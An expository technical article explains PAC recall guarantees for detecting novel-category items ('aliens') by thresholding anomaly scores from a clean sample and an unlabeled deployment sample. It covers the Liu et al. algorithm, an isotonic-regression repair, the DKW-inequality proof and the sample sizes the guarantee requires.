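# Recall guarantees for detecting new categories from a clean sample and an unlabeled deployment sample

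## Detecting aliens with a score and a threshold

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort items into a fixed set of categories. An ordinary classifier assigns every item to one of those categories, so an item from a category absent from its training data gets a wrong label with no warning. Open category detection is the problem of spotting such items, which researchers call aliens. Items from the known categories are called nominal. Since 2018, a small family of methods has addressed one part of the problem, which is to guarantee in advance that a chosen share of the aliens, say 95%, will be flagged.

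### The insect survey

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, motivate the problem with a survey of freshwater insects. A classifier sorts specimens by species, and scientists use the results to detect important changes in the environment. Any real sample contains some species missing from the training data. The classifier assigns these specimens to species it was trained on, and the scientists draw wrong conclusions. Liu and colleagues want the system to raise an alarm on, for example, 95% of such specimens. A scientist examines every alarm, so false alarms waste the scientist's time.

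The example is based on a real system called BugID. *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples* (Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues, 2010) describes how it handles and classifies small animals that live on the beds of streams and lakes. Users can set a threshold for rejecting specimens, a taxonomic expert can identify the rejected ones later, and new species can eventually be added to the training set. Users have to choose the threshold themselves, which is hard when they want to miss few aliens and have no labeled examples of them.

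A classifier's own confidence is a poor guide to novelty, so having it abstain when its confidence is low is not a reliable substitute for a separate alarm. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, reports experiments by the group of Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who worked on both BugID and the 2018 paper. As the training set grew, a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) became very confident that items from novel classes belonged to the known ones. The group saw a similar effect in a neural network that it trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then tested on sprites from the video game NetHack. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of work on recognition in open worlds, notes more generally that an unknown input need not look uncertain to a learning system, and that adding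 a "garbage" category for everything else does not suffice.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The more common approach is to train an anomaly detector on a clean sample, a set of items known to be nominal. The detector gives each new item an anomaly score, which is higher for items less like the clean data. Liu and colleagues ran most of their experiments with the Isolation Forest detector, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008. An Isolation Forest builds many trees, each of which repeatedly splits a random subsample of the clean items, at random values of randomly chosen features, until every item is alone. Unusual items are easy to separate, so an item that ends up alone after few splits, on average over the trees, gets a high score.

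The user then picks a threshold, τ, and the system raises an alarm on every item that scores above it. Recall is the share of aliens that raise an alarm, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false alarm rate is the share of nominal items that raise an alarm. Suppose a survey collects 800 nominal insects and 200 aliens, and at some threshold the system raises an alarm on 190 aliens and 289 nominal insects. Recall is 95%, the miss rate 5% and the false alarm rate 36%. The scientist has 479 insects to look at, and ten aliens are counted as known species. A higher threshold could reduce the false alarms to 40, or 5% of the nominal insects, and leave the scientist 168 insects to look at, but the system would then miss 72 aliens.

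These rates all follow from cumulative distribution functions (CDFs). The CDF of a set of scores gives the share of scores at or below any value x. If F0 is the CDF of the nominal items' scores and Fa is the CDF of the aliens' scores, then at threshold τ the miss rate is Fa(τ), recall is 1 − Fa(τ), and the false alarm rate is 1 − F0(τ). A quantile goes from a share back to a score, so the 0.05 quantile of Fa is the value with 5% of the alien scores at or below it. Setting τ to that value therefore gives 95% recall, while setting it to the 0.95 quantile of F0 gives a 5% false alarm rate.

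The scores of aliens and nominal items usually overlap, so no threshold can catch every alien without also flagging some nominal items. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the work, shows how much the overlap varies in two plots of Isolation Forest scores. On Shuttle, a data set from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, the aliens score well above the nominal items, and high recall brings few false alarms. On a set of handwritten digits from the same repository, the two distributions overlap, and high recall brings many false alarms.

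### Why clean data cannot fix the miss rate

The insect counts above come from a made-up example in which the nominal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the alien scores follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2. The 0.95 quantile of the nominal scores is 1.645. Finding it requires only scoring enough clean insects and taking the value that 5% of them exceed, so clean data are enough to set the false alarm rate without any information about the aliens.

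The first two columns of the table show the result of changing only the aliens, while the nominal insects, the detector and the threshold of 1.645 stay the same. The last column gives the number of insects that should score at or below the threshold in a fresh catch of 1,000 that includes 200 aliens.

| Mean of the alien scores | Miss rate at τ = 1.645 | Insects at or below τ, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
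| 1 | 74% | 908 |
| 2 | 36% | 832 |
| 3 | 9% | 778 |

The clean sample is identical in all three rows, so no calculation on it can distinguish a miss rate of 9% from one of 74%. The miss rate depends on Fa, and clean items carry no information about Fa. With labeled aliens, we could estimate the miss rate, but Liu and colleagues remark that the task exists because labeled aliens are unavailable.

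Liu and colleagues (2018) review earlier methods for open category detection and found none that lets the user set recall directly. One-class support vector machines, which Schölkopf and colleagues proposed in 2001, learn a boundary around a single class and flag whatever falls outside it. They generalized poorly to this problem, and later fixes did not let the user control recall. Classifiers with a reject option, which date back to Chow (1970), measure confidence among the known categories, so they can assign an alien to one of those categories with high confidence. Scheirer and colleagues (2013) formalized "open space", the region of possible inputs away from the training data, and built variants of support vector machines around the idea. Da, Yu and Zhou (2014) used unlabeled data containing novel categories to adjust a classifier's decision boundary, but without a guarantee about the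 share of aliens caught. Methods for deep networks, such as Bendale and Boult's (2016), look for signs of an alien in the network's internal activations and also lack this guarantee. Blanchard and colleagues (2010) come closest, since they also work with clean data and an unlabeled mixture, but they maximize recall under a cap on false alarms, so the user sets the false alarm rate and not the recall.

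### What the unlabeled sample adds

The missing information about the aliens is in the deployment sample, an unlabeled mix of nominal and alien items that a working system collects anyway during use. Nobody knows which items are alien, but the aliens still affect the scores of the sample as a whole, as the last column of the table shows.

In the middle row, the scientist catches 1,000 new insects, scores them, and finds 832 at or below 1.645. She knows from the clean sample that 95% of nominal insects score that low, and she believes from experience that one insect in five is an alien. So about 760 of the 832 should be nominal (95% of 800), which leaves 72 aliens at or below the threshold. That is 36% of the 200 aliens in the catch, which is the true miss rate, and she found it without labeling any aliens. The same subtraction gives 74% and 9% for the other rows. Repeating it at other thresholds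 gives all of Fa, from which she can pick the threshold that misses 5%. Liu and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm.

The subtraction requires the share of aliens in the deployment sample, which neither sample gives directly. Liu and colleagues call this share α, the alien fraction. They acknowledge that a useful upper bound on α will not always be available, but think people can often choose a reasonable value from domain knowledge, earlier data, or inspection of some of the deployment items. For the insect survey, they expect scientists to have decent estimates. Choosing this value is the hardest part of using the method, and much of the later work deals with what happens when it is wrong or missing.

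The 832 in the example is an expected count, and the count in a real catch of 1,000 insects would typically differ from it by about a dozen. That is a small share of 1,000, but the estimate attributes the whole error to the 200 aliens, which shifts their estimated miss rate by about six percentage points. The clean sample is also subject to chance, so any recall guarantee has to allow for sampling error in both samples.

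In machine learning theory, such a guarantee usually takes the form "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" refers to a margin, ε. The user gives the algorithm a miss rate q, and the theory guarantees a miss rate of at most η = q + ε. "Probably" refers to a small chance, δ, that the samples are so unrepresentative that even this looser guarantee fails. For example, suppose q = 0.04, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. If someone repeated the whole procedure many times, collecting both samples and setting the threshold anew each time, the threshold would have a recall of at least 95% in at least 95% of the repetitions. Smaller values of ε and δ make the guarantee stronger but require more data.

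The work first appeared as a paper, *Can We Achieve Open Category Detection with Guarantees?*, at the AAAI workshop *Engineering Dependable and Secure Machine Learning Systems* on February 3, 2018. The full version followed that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Stockholm, where Liu and colleagues wrote that they believed theirs was the first guarantee of its kind for this problem. The Future of Life Institute provided part of the funding, and Kumar lists a recommended grant of $200,000 for Dietterich's project on AI systems that face "unknown unknowns". The extended version came out in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) in February 2022, with the statistician Debashis Mondal as an additional author. It keeps the algorithm and the main theorem and adds an analysis of how to divide a fixed budget of items between the two samples, a bound on the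 false alarm rate, and a comparison of nine ways to estimate α from data.

### The formal setting

Both papers set the problem up in the same way. There is a distribution D0 of nominal items and a distribution Da of aliens, both unknown. The clean sample consists of k items, each an independent draw from D0. The deployment sample consists of n items, also independent of one another: with probability α an item is an alien from Da, and with probability 1 − α it is a nominal item from D0. The deployment scores then have a CDF, Fm, that is a weighted average of the other two:

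Fm(x) = (1 − α)·F0(x) + α·Fa(x)

This equation generalizes the insect arithmetic. In the middle row of the table, where x = 1.645, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.832.

This method relies on two assumptions. Nominal items in deployment must follow the same distribution as the clean sample, or 760 would be the wrong number to subtract in the example. Da must also stay fixed, so that the aliens the system meets after someone sets the threshold have the same mix of kinds as those in the deployment sample. Liu and colleagues consider the second assumption appropriate for the insect survey, but not for settings where an adversary chooses the aliens. They say that a PAC guarantee makes no sense in those settings.

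The alien fraction, by contrast, can change after the threshold is set without affecting recall. Recall is the share of aliens that are detected, so a threshold set on a catch with 20% aliens has the same recall in a stream with 2% aliens, provided they are the same kinds of alien.

The guarantee covers recall but not the false alarm rate, which depends on the quality of the detector. If the detector scores aliens and nominal insects alike, a threshold that catches 95% of the aliens also raises false alarms on 95% of the nominal insects, and the scientist must examine nearly the whole catch.

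## Computing the threshold from two samples

The scientist's subtraction for the insect catch can be written as a formula. Moving the nominal term to the other side of the mixture equation and dividing by α gives the aliens' CDF at every score x:

Fa(x) = (Fm(x) − (1 − α)·F0(x)) / α

The right-hand side requires no labeled aliens. If the user knew F0, Fm and α exactly, setting the threshold at the q quantile of Fa would give a recall of 1 − q. In practice, the user has only a finite sample from each of F0 and Fm.

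### The algorithm

Algorithm 1 of Liu and colleagues replaces each exact CDF with a sample estimate, written with a hat. Its inputs are the clean sample, the deployment sample, α and the miss rate q.

1. Score every item in both samples with the anomaly detector.
2. Form the two empirical CDFs. F̂0(x) is the share of clean scores at or below x, and F̂m(x) is the share of deployment scores at or below x.
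3. Compute F̂a(x) = (F̂m(x) − (1 − α)·F̂0(x)) / α.
4. Return the largest observed score u, from either sample, for which F̂a(u) ≤ q. This is the threshold τ.

Step 1 needs care because the detector was trained on the clean items, and detectors tend to give their own training items lower scores than fresh items from the same categories. F̂0 would then be too high, so the subtraction would remove too much and the threshold would end up too high. Liu and colleagues avoid this by scoring each clean item only with the Isolation Forest trees that were not trained on it. Each of their 1,000 trees uses a random 20% of the clean items, so about 800 trees are available to score each one. They score the deployment items with the whole forest. They therefore do not need to set aside part of the clean sample for validation.

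If the clean data contain several known categories, Liu and colleagues train one forest per category and use each item's lowest score as its final score. An insect therefore gets a high score only if it looks unusual for every known species.

Step 4 checks only observed scores because F̂0 and F̂m are step functions that change only at those scores, so F̂a is constant between them. Usually many scores qualify, and using the largest as the threshold raises the fewest false alarms. The proof of the recall guarantee, explained in the next section, works for any qualifying score, so choosing the largest only saves the user's time.

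### A worked example

Suppose each sample has 1,000 items, α is 0.2 and q is 0.05. A real run would check up to 2,000 observed scores, but for simplicity the table has only four candidates.

| Score u | Clean share, F̂0(u) | Deployment share, F̂m(u) | Nominal part, 0.8 × F̂0(u) | Estimated alien share, F̂a(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.638 | 0.640 | −0.01 |
| 0.55 | 0.900 | 0.722 | 0.720 | 0.01 |
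| 0.60 | 0.960 | 0.778 | 0.768 | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 0.985 | 0.806 | 0.788 | 0.09 |

The deployment sample has 778 items with scores at or below 0.60. About 800 of the 1,000 deployment items should be nominal, and 96% of those, or 768, should score this low. That leaves 10 aliens, which is 5% of the expected 200, so 0.60 just qualifies. At 0.65 the remainder is 18 aliens, or 9%, which is too many, so the threshold is 0.60.

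Since 4% of the clean items score above the threshold of 0.60, about 4% of nominal items will raise a false alarm. Of the 222 deployment items above the threshold, about 32 should be nominal and 190 alien.

This result depends on very few items. If ten deployment items that scored just above 0.60 had scored just below it, the count would be 788 and the remainder 20, so the estimated alien share at 0.60 would be 10% instead of 5%. The score of 0.60 would then no longer qualify, so the threshold would drop to 0.55 and the false alarm rate would rise to 10%.

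A difference of ten items is ordinary because, as with the insect catch, the deployment count varies by about a dozen from one sample of 1,000 to the next. The clean count adds a smaller error, and the two errors together give the 5% estimate a standard error of about 7 points.

### Why the estimate can be negative, or fall

A true CDF starts at 0, never decreases and ends at 1. F̂0 and F̂m have these properties, but F̂a may not, because it is the difference between two noisy estimates.

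When u moves up past a deployment score, F̂m rises by 1/1,000, and dividing by α turns this into a rise of 0.5 points in F̂a. When u passes a clean score, F̂0 rises by 1/1,000 and F̂a falls by 0.4 points. Over a long range of scores, the rises outnumber the falls in about the right proportion, so the curve has roughly the right shape. Over a short range, the chance order of clean and deployment scores determines whether the estimate rises or falls. Between 0.60 and 0.65 in the example, the estimate should rise by 4 points, but the standard error of that rise is about 3.3 points, so in roughly one pair of samples out of nine the estimate at 0.65 would be lower than the one at 0.60.

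Negative values have the same cause. Hardly any aliens in the example score below 0.50, so the true alien share there is close to zero. Based on the clean sample, the user expects 640 nominal deployment items at or below 0.50, but the deployment sample has only 638 items there in total. The difference is −2 items, so the formula gives an estimated alien share of −1%.

All these errors grow as α shrinks, because the formula divides by α. At α = 0.2, it multiplies an error in F̂m by 5 and an error in F̂0 by 4. At α = 0.01, the multipliers are 100 and 99.

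### Why the threshold tends to come out too high

Because the algorithm takes the largest qualifying score, errors in the estimate push the threshold up more often than down. Suppose the shares in the table are the true ones, and chance leaves a new deployment sample with 796 items at or below 0.65 instead of 806. The estimate at 0.65 is then 4%, so the algorithm returns 0.65 and the system misses 9% of the aliens instead of 5%. If the sample had 816 items there, the estimate would be 14%, and the algorithm would still reject 0.65 and return 0.60.

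More generally, a single estimate that is too low, at any score above the correct threshold, is enough to raise the threshold. An estimate that is too high lowers the threshold only if no higher score qualifies. A real sample has hundreds or thousands of scores, and each one above the correct threshold is another chance for the estimate to fall below q.

Liu and colleagues found this pattern in experiments on synthetic data. Each item has nine normally distributed features, and each alien has three or four of them shifted upward by three standard deviations. The thresholds were often too high, so recall fell short of the target, especially when the samples and α were small.

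In the paper's smallest setting, α is 0.01 and each sample has 100 items, so the deployment sample is expected to contain one alien. Each deployment score at or below a candidate threshold raises F̂a by 100 percentage points, and each clean score lowers it by 99. A candidate therefore qualifies if more clean scores than deployment scores lie at or below it. Otherwise, it qualifies only if the two counts are equal and it is among the very lowest scores. The value of q has almost no effect on which candidates qualify.

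If the highest of all 200 scores belongs to a deployment item, the threshold is the second-highest score, and the algorithm flags only one item in the sample. A deployment item has the highest score in half of all draws even when every item is nominal. Accordingly, average recall in this setting was 71.0% whether Liu and colleagues set the target at 98%, 95% or 90%. The median false alarm rate at the 95% target was 0.6%, roughly the rate expected from a threshold just below the top of 200 scores. The exact threshold for 95% recall would have given a false alarm rate of 5.1%.

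### Repairing the estimate

Statisticians had met the same defect in other mixture problems. Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, study a sample that mixes a known background distribution with an unknown one. In one of their examples, foreground stars from the Milky Way contaminate observations of a distant galaxy, and physical models describe the foreground. They use the same subtraction formula. Only one of its two terms is noisy because they know the background exactly, but the estimate can still decrease or leave the range from 0 to 1.

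Patra and Sen replace the estimate with the closest valid CDF, measured by squared differences at the observed points. They show that isotonic regression followed by clipping finds this CDF. Isotonic regression finds the closest curve that never decreases, and clipping sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

A simple procedure called pool-adjacent-violators computes the isotonic regression. It goes through the estimates from the lowest score to the highest. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their average. If that average is still lower than the value before the pair, it pools that value in as well, and so on. A careful implementation takes time proportional to the number of points.

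If the deployment sample in the worked example has ten too many items at or below 0.60 and ten too few at or below 0.65, the four estimates become −1%, 1%, 10% and 4%. The last two are in the wrong order, so the procedure replaces both with their average, 7%, and clipping changes the −1% to 0. The plain algorithm would have returned 0.65, since 4% is below the 5% limit. After the repair, the largest qualifying score is 0.55, which raises the false alarm rate from 1.5% to 10%.

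The repair never raises the threshold. Above the plain threshold, every estimate exceeds q. Pooling joins a stretch of scores to a later stretch only when the later one has a lower average, so the pooled value is at least as high as the later average. Any block that extends past the plain threshold therefore has a value above q, and no score above that threshold can qualify. On the same data, the repaired algorithm has at least as much recall as the plain one and at least as many false alarms. A recall guarantee for the plain algorithm therefore also holds for the repaired one, and the practical question is how many extra false alarms come with the extra recall.

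### What the repair did in experiments

Liu and colleagues ran both versions on the synthetic data, repeating each setting 100 times. The table gives average results at a 95% recall target. "Isotonic" means isotonic regression followed by clipping, and the last column is the average false alarm rate of the exact threshold for 95% recall.

| α | Items in each sample | Recall, plain | Recall, isotonic | False alarms, plain | False alarms, isotonic | False alarms, exact threshold |
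|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 71.0% | 92.9% | 3.3% | 50.9% | 5.2% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 91.8% | 98.1% | 5.4% | 49.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.20 | 1,000 | 94.9% | 96.8% | 1.8% | 27.3% | 1.2% |
| 0.20 | 10,000 | 94.9% | 95.2% | 1.4% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.50 | 10,000 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

In the smallest setting, the repair recovers most of the missing recall but flags half of all nominal items. With many aliens in the deployment sample, the estimate is already close to a proper CDF and the repair changes nothing. In the settings between these two, it mostly adds false alarms. In the third row, which has the same sample sizes and α as the worked example, the plain algorithm already had 94.9% recall, and the repair added two percentage points while multiplying the false alarms by fifteen.

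The false alarm rates near 50% probably come from noise in the middle of the score range. With 10,000 items in each sample and α at 0.01, the deployment sample contains about 100 aliens. Around the median nominal score, the clean and deployment counts each vary by about 50 items from sample to sample, so their difference varies by about 70. With only 100 aliens, that is an error of about 70 percentage points in F̂a. Near the top of the range, only a few nominal items score above u, so the error is much smaller.

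Noise in the middle of the score range has little effect on the plain algorithm, which searches down from the top and returns the first qualifying score. With isotonic regression, that noise can change the threshold. When a large chance bump in the middle is followed by lower estimates, the procedure averages them together, which can lift the later estimates above q and move the threshold below the bump. The threshold's final position is nearly arbitrary, and a threshold at a random position among the nominal scores would flag half of them on average, close to the 50.9% average reported in the smallest setting. The spread between runs fits this account. The reported interval around that average is 8 points either way. If it is a standard 95% interval, the standard deviation between runs is about 41 points, close to the maximum of about 50 for a rate between 0 and 100%, so some runs must have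 flagged very few nominal items and others nearly all of them.

A user who wants more recall can usually get it with fewer false alarms by lowering q in the plain algorithm than by switching to the isotonic version. With α at 0.20 and 1,000 items in each sample, the plain algorithm with q at 0.02 reached 97.2% recall with 9.8% false alarms. The isotonic version with q at 0.05 reached slightly less recall, 96.8%, with 27.3% false alarms. Lowering q does not help in the smallest setting, where the plain algorithm gives nearly the same threshold for any reasonable q. The isotonic version is a poor alternative there because its false alarm rate is 50%, and a larger deployment sample would be more useful.

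The results do not depend on the Isolation Forest. Liu and colleagues repeated the synthetic experiments with LODA, Tomáš Pevný's 2015 detector, which combines many random one-dimensional projections of the data. In the smallest setting, the repair raised recall from 71.9% to 97.2% and false alarms from 9.5% to 56.6%. On real satellite measurements from Landsat, with LODA, α at 0.1 and a 95% target, it raised recall from 92.4% to 95.2% and false alarms from 12.7% to 43.0%. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with an Isolation Forest and α at 0.4, recall and the false alarm rate were the same to three decimal places with and without the repair.

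Liu and colleagues left the repair out of Algorithm 1 in both papers because, they write, it did not improve the algorithm's overall performance.

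## What the recall guarantee says and why it holds

On small samples, Algorithm 1 tends to set the threshold too high, so recall falls short of the target. Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues gives a sample size large enough to keep the shortfall within a margin ε that the user chooses, except in a small share of draws.

### The theorem

Suppose the clean sample and the deployment sample contain n items each, and the user knows α. The user picks a miss rate q to give the algorithm, a margin ε between 0 and 1 − q, and a failure probability δ. If

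n > ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε²) · ((2 − α)/α)²

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold that Algorithm 1 returns has a recall of at least 1 − η, where η = q + ε.

For example, suppose one insect in five is an alien and the scientist wants at least 90% recall in at least 95% of draws. She could choose q = 0.01, ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.05. The formula then requires just under 22,000 insects in each sample.

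Just before the theorem, both papers mistakenly call η "the target alien detection rate". The theorem guarantees a detection rate of 1 − η, so η is a miss rate. A reader who took the phrase literally and set η to 0.95 would get a guaranteed detection rate of only 5%.

### How far a sample can stray from its distribution

The proof relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of an empirical CDF. Take n independent draws from any distribution with CDF F, and let F̂ be the share of draws at or below each value. For any t > 0, the inequality is

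P(|F̂(x) − F(x)| > t for some x) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

With 1,000 draws, for instance, there is at least a 95% chance that F̂ is within 4.3 percentage points of F at every x. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) describes this as a confidence band, a strip of constant width around the empirical curve that contains the whole true curve with high probability.

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a bound of this form in 1956, but with an unspecified constant in place of the 2. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, showed that 2 is enough and that no smaller constant works.

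Liu and colleagues assume that F0 and Fa are continuous, meaning that no single score has a positive probability. Real detectors can violate this, for example when many items have identical features and so get identical scores. However, the inequality holds for every distribution function, "continuous or not", according to MIT's course notes *Empirical Distribution Functions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tests, and the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Test* (2012), which also explain that jumps in F tend to make the largest error smaller. The rest of the proof does not use continuity either.

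### The proof

Algorithm 1 estimates the aliens' CDF by subtraction, so its error comes from the errors in the two empirical CDFs. At any given score, let Em be the error of F̂m, meaning the estimated share minus the true one, and let E0 and Ea be the errors of F̂0 and F̂a. Subtracting the exact formula for Fa from the estimated one gives

Ea = (Em − (1 − α)·E0) / α

Suppose F̂m and F̂0 are both within t of the truth at every score. In the worst case, one is too high and the other too low, so their errors add. The error in F̂a is then at most t/α + t(1 − α)/α = t(2 − α)/α. At α = 0.2 this is 5t + 4t = 9t. To keep the error in F̂a within ε, it is enough to have t = εα/(2 − α). In the insect example, where ε is 9 percentage points, it is enough for both empirical CDFs to be within one point of the truth.

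The inequality gives the number of items needed for this. Liu and colleagues allow each sample a probability of 1 − √(1 − δ) of straying further than t. The samples are independent, so the probability that both stay within t is at least √(1 − δ) · √(1 − δ) = 1 − δ. Setting 2·exp(−2nt²) equal to 1 − √(1 − δ) and solving for n gives

n = ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) / (2t²)

and substituting t = εα/(2 − α) gives the sample size in the theorem.

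The square roots make little difference. At δ = 0.05 they allow each sample a failure probability of 2.53%. Splitting δ in half would allow 2.5% and would work even if the samples were not independent.

What remains is the threshold itself. Algorithm 1 returns a score τ with F̂a(τ) ≤ q. If F̂a is within ε of Fa at every score, it is within ε at τ, so

Fa(τ) ≤ F̂a(τ) + ε ≤ q + ε = η

Fa(τ) is the miss rate, so recall is at least 1 − η. An unlucky sample may contain no score that qualifies. The papers do not discuss this case, but flagging every item then gives 100% recall, so the guarantee still holds.

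The proof is conservative in two ways. It adds the largest error of F̂m to the largest error of F̂0, although these may occur at different scores or partly cancel. It also bounds errors in both directions, although only an estimate that is too low can reduce recall. F̂a is too low when F̂m is too low or F̂0 is too high, and Massart's one-sided inequality bounds the probability of each by exp(−2nt²), without the factor of 2 in the two-sided version. With this bound, the insect example would need about 18,400 items in each sample instead of about 21,800.

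### Why the bound has to cover every score

A bound on the error of F̂a at a single score would cover only a threshold fixed before seeing the data. Algorithm 1 chooses its threshold by searching the data, and it tends to pick one where the estimate is too low by chance. Even if a large error is unlikely at any given score, it may be quite likely at one of the scores it searches.

The uniform bound avoids this problem. With probability at least 1 − δ, no score has an error larger than ε, so the bound holds for whichever score the algorithm picks. It is no looser than Hoeffding's inequality of 1963, a standard bound for a single score fixed in advance, which has the same right-hand side, 2·exp(−2nt²).

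The band has constant width, so it is wider than necessary at the ends of the distribution, where empirical CDFs vary less. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, proves a local version whose width adapts to the range of scores. For large samples, his bound is less than half as wide as the usual one where F is 0.95 or more. With a good detector, the threshold falls in that range of the nominal scores, so the clean sample's share of the error could shrink a lot. The deployment sample's share would shrink less. If 20% of its items are aliens and the threshold catches 95% of them, at least 19% of the sample lies above the threshold, so Fm is at most 0.81 there.

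### Why the detector's quality does not enter

The proof uses the detector only through the CDFs of its scores, and the inequality holds for every distribution. The required sample size therefore doesn't depend on the detector's accuracy, the number of features or the complexity of the model. If the user knows α exactly, even a detector that assigns scores at random meets the recall guarantee. A user who has only an upper bound on α also needs an admissible detector, meaning that for every threshold, the fraction of nominal scores above it is no larger than the fraction of deployment scores above it.

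The theorem requires a fixed detector, because the clean scores are independent draws from F0 only if the detector was settled without using those clean items. Liu and colleagues scored each clean item with only the trees that had not been trained on it. This should remove most of the bias, but the clean scores still depend on one another through the shared trees, and each comes from fewer trees than a deployment item's score, so the theorem does not strictly cover this procedure. A user who wants the guarantee to apply exactly can train the detector on a separate set of clean items, which leaves fewer for setting the threshold.

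### An upper estimate of the false alarm rate

The clean sample can also show how many false alarms to expect. The share of clean items above the threshold, 1 − F̂0(τ), estimates the false alarm rate, and a corollary in the 2022 paper adds a margin for sampling error. If

n > ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ/2))) · (1/ε²) · ((2 − α)/α)²

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, recall is at least 1 − η and the false alarm rate is at most 1 − F̂0(τ) + ε0, where ε0 = √(ln(4/δ) / (2n)).

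In the proof, δ is split evenly between recall and the false alarm rate, so δ/2 replaces δ. In the insect example, this raises the requirement to about 25,300 items per sample, and ε0 is 0.9 percentage points. If 4% of the clean insects score above the threshold, the scientist can conclude that the false alarm rate is below 5%. The margin for false alarms is about a tenth of the margin for recall because she measures false alarms directly on clean items, without subtracting anything or dividing by α.

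But the extra items are unnecessary, because whenever the argument for Theorem 1 succeeds, F̂0 is already within t = εα/(2 − α) of F0 at every score, including the threshold. The original 21,800 or so items therefore support both statements at once, with a margin of one percentage point on the false alarm rate.

The corollary gives a false alarm rate only after the algorithm has set the threshold, so the user can't choose one in advance. A single threshold determines both rates, so fixing recall also fixes the false alarm rate, at a value that depends on the shapes of F0 and Fa. In the earlier bell-curve example, where the two mean scores are 2 apart, the exact threshold for 95% recall gives 36% false alarms, and more data would not lower that rate. To get 95% recall with 5% false alarms, the scientist would need a detector that separated the two means by about 3.3.

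She can still choose among the available combinations. Liu and colleagues suggest using the two samples to estimate how the false alarm rate changes with the threshold, and choosing q from that estimate. The uniform bound justifies this, because the event that F̂a is within ε everywhere does not depend on q. She can run the algorithm with ten values of q on the same samples and keep the result she prefers without increasing δ. To choose freely among ten detectors, however, she would have to divide δ by ten, because each detector has its own score distributions and its own chance of an unlucky sample.

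### What the guarantee leaves open

The recall in the theorem is the probability of detecting a new alien drawn from Da, so the system can detect a smaller share of the aliens in any one catch. If the threshold's recall is exactly 95% and a catch contains 20 aliens, there is about a 26% chance that the system misses two or more. The failure probability δ, by contrast, applies once, when the user sets the threshold. If the samples were unlucky, the same low recall applies to every later catch until someone resets the threshold, and the unlabeled data do not reveal the problem.

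Recall is also an average over all kinds of aliens. Suppose 4% of the aliens belong to one species that closely resembles a known one, and the detector gives every specimen of it low scores. The system could miss that whole species and still have 95% recall if it caught nearly all the other aliens. In general, if a category makes up a share w of the aliens, its own miss rate could be as high as η/w, because all the misses could fall on it.

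| Category's share of all aliens | Lowest recall for the category that is compatible with 95% overall |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | 0% |

Misses are likely to concentrate in this way, because the lowest-scoring aliens are those that look most like known categories. The recall figures from experiments are also averages. In one test, Liu and colleagues treated 800 classes from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, as aliens and measured an average recall of 94.9% when α was 0.4. If the classes are equally common, the method could have missed every image from 40 of them and still reached that average.

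A user who worries about rare categories can choose a smaller η. With η = 0.02, the system must catch at least half of any category that makes up 4% of the aliens. But ε has to be smaller than η, so a smaller η requires much larger samples, and the lower threshold causes more false alarms.

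## How many samples the guarantee needs

Suppose a user wants a guaranteed recall of 90% with δ = 0.05. An even division of the allowed miss rate gives q = ε = 0.05. Theorem 1 then requires these sample sizes:

| Alien fraction, α | Items needed in each sample | Aliens expected in the deployment sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,900 | 3,900 |
| 0.2 | 70,800 | 14,200 |
| 0.1 | 315,000 | 31,500 |
| 0.05 | 1.33 million | 66,500 |
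| 0.01 | 34.6 million | 346,000 |

The failure probability δ has little effect on these numbers because it appears inside a logarithm. Lowering it from 5% to 1% adds 37% to the sample size, and lowering it to 0.1% adds 90%. The margin matters much more, since halving ε quadruples the sample size. The alien fraction matters most, because users can't choose it and it can be very small.

### Why rare aliens are so expensive

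If an expert labeled every item in the deployment sample, the scientist could estimate the miss rate directly from the aliens. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, 738 labeled aliens would be enough to estimate it to within 5 points at every score with 95% probability. She would expect to find that many among 7,400 items at α = 0.1, or among 74,000 at α = 0.01. So with labels, the required sample size grows like 1/α only because aliens are harder to find when they are rare.

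Without labels, she depends on the subtraction, which magnifies errors when α is small. For a margin of 5 points on recall, both empirical CDFs must be within 0.26 points of the true CDFs at α = 0.1, and within 0.025 points at α = 0.01. The error of an empirical CDF shrinks like 1/√n, so a tolerance about ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many items, which is why the theorem has a 1/α² term. Working without labels takes 43 times as many deployment items as labeling everything at α = 0.1, and 469 times as many at α = 0.01.

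Liu and colleagues say that their guarantee takes more data than standard PAC guarantees on prediction accuracy because it requires estimating a small quantile of the alien scores. A small target miss rate does require a small ε. But raising the guaranteed recall from 90% to 95%, with the miss rate still divided evenly, multiplies the sample size by four, while lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies it by forty.

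### The margin that a given sample supports

Most users have a fixed amount of data and want to know what it can guarantee. Solving the theorem for ε gives the smallest margin that n items in each sample support:

ε = ((2 − α)/α) · √( ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) / (2n) )

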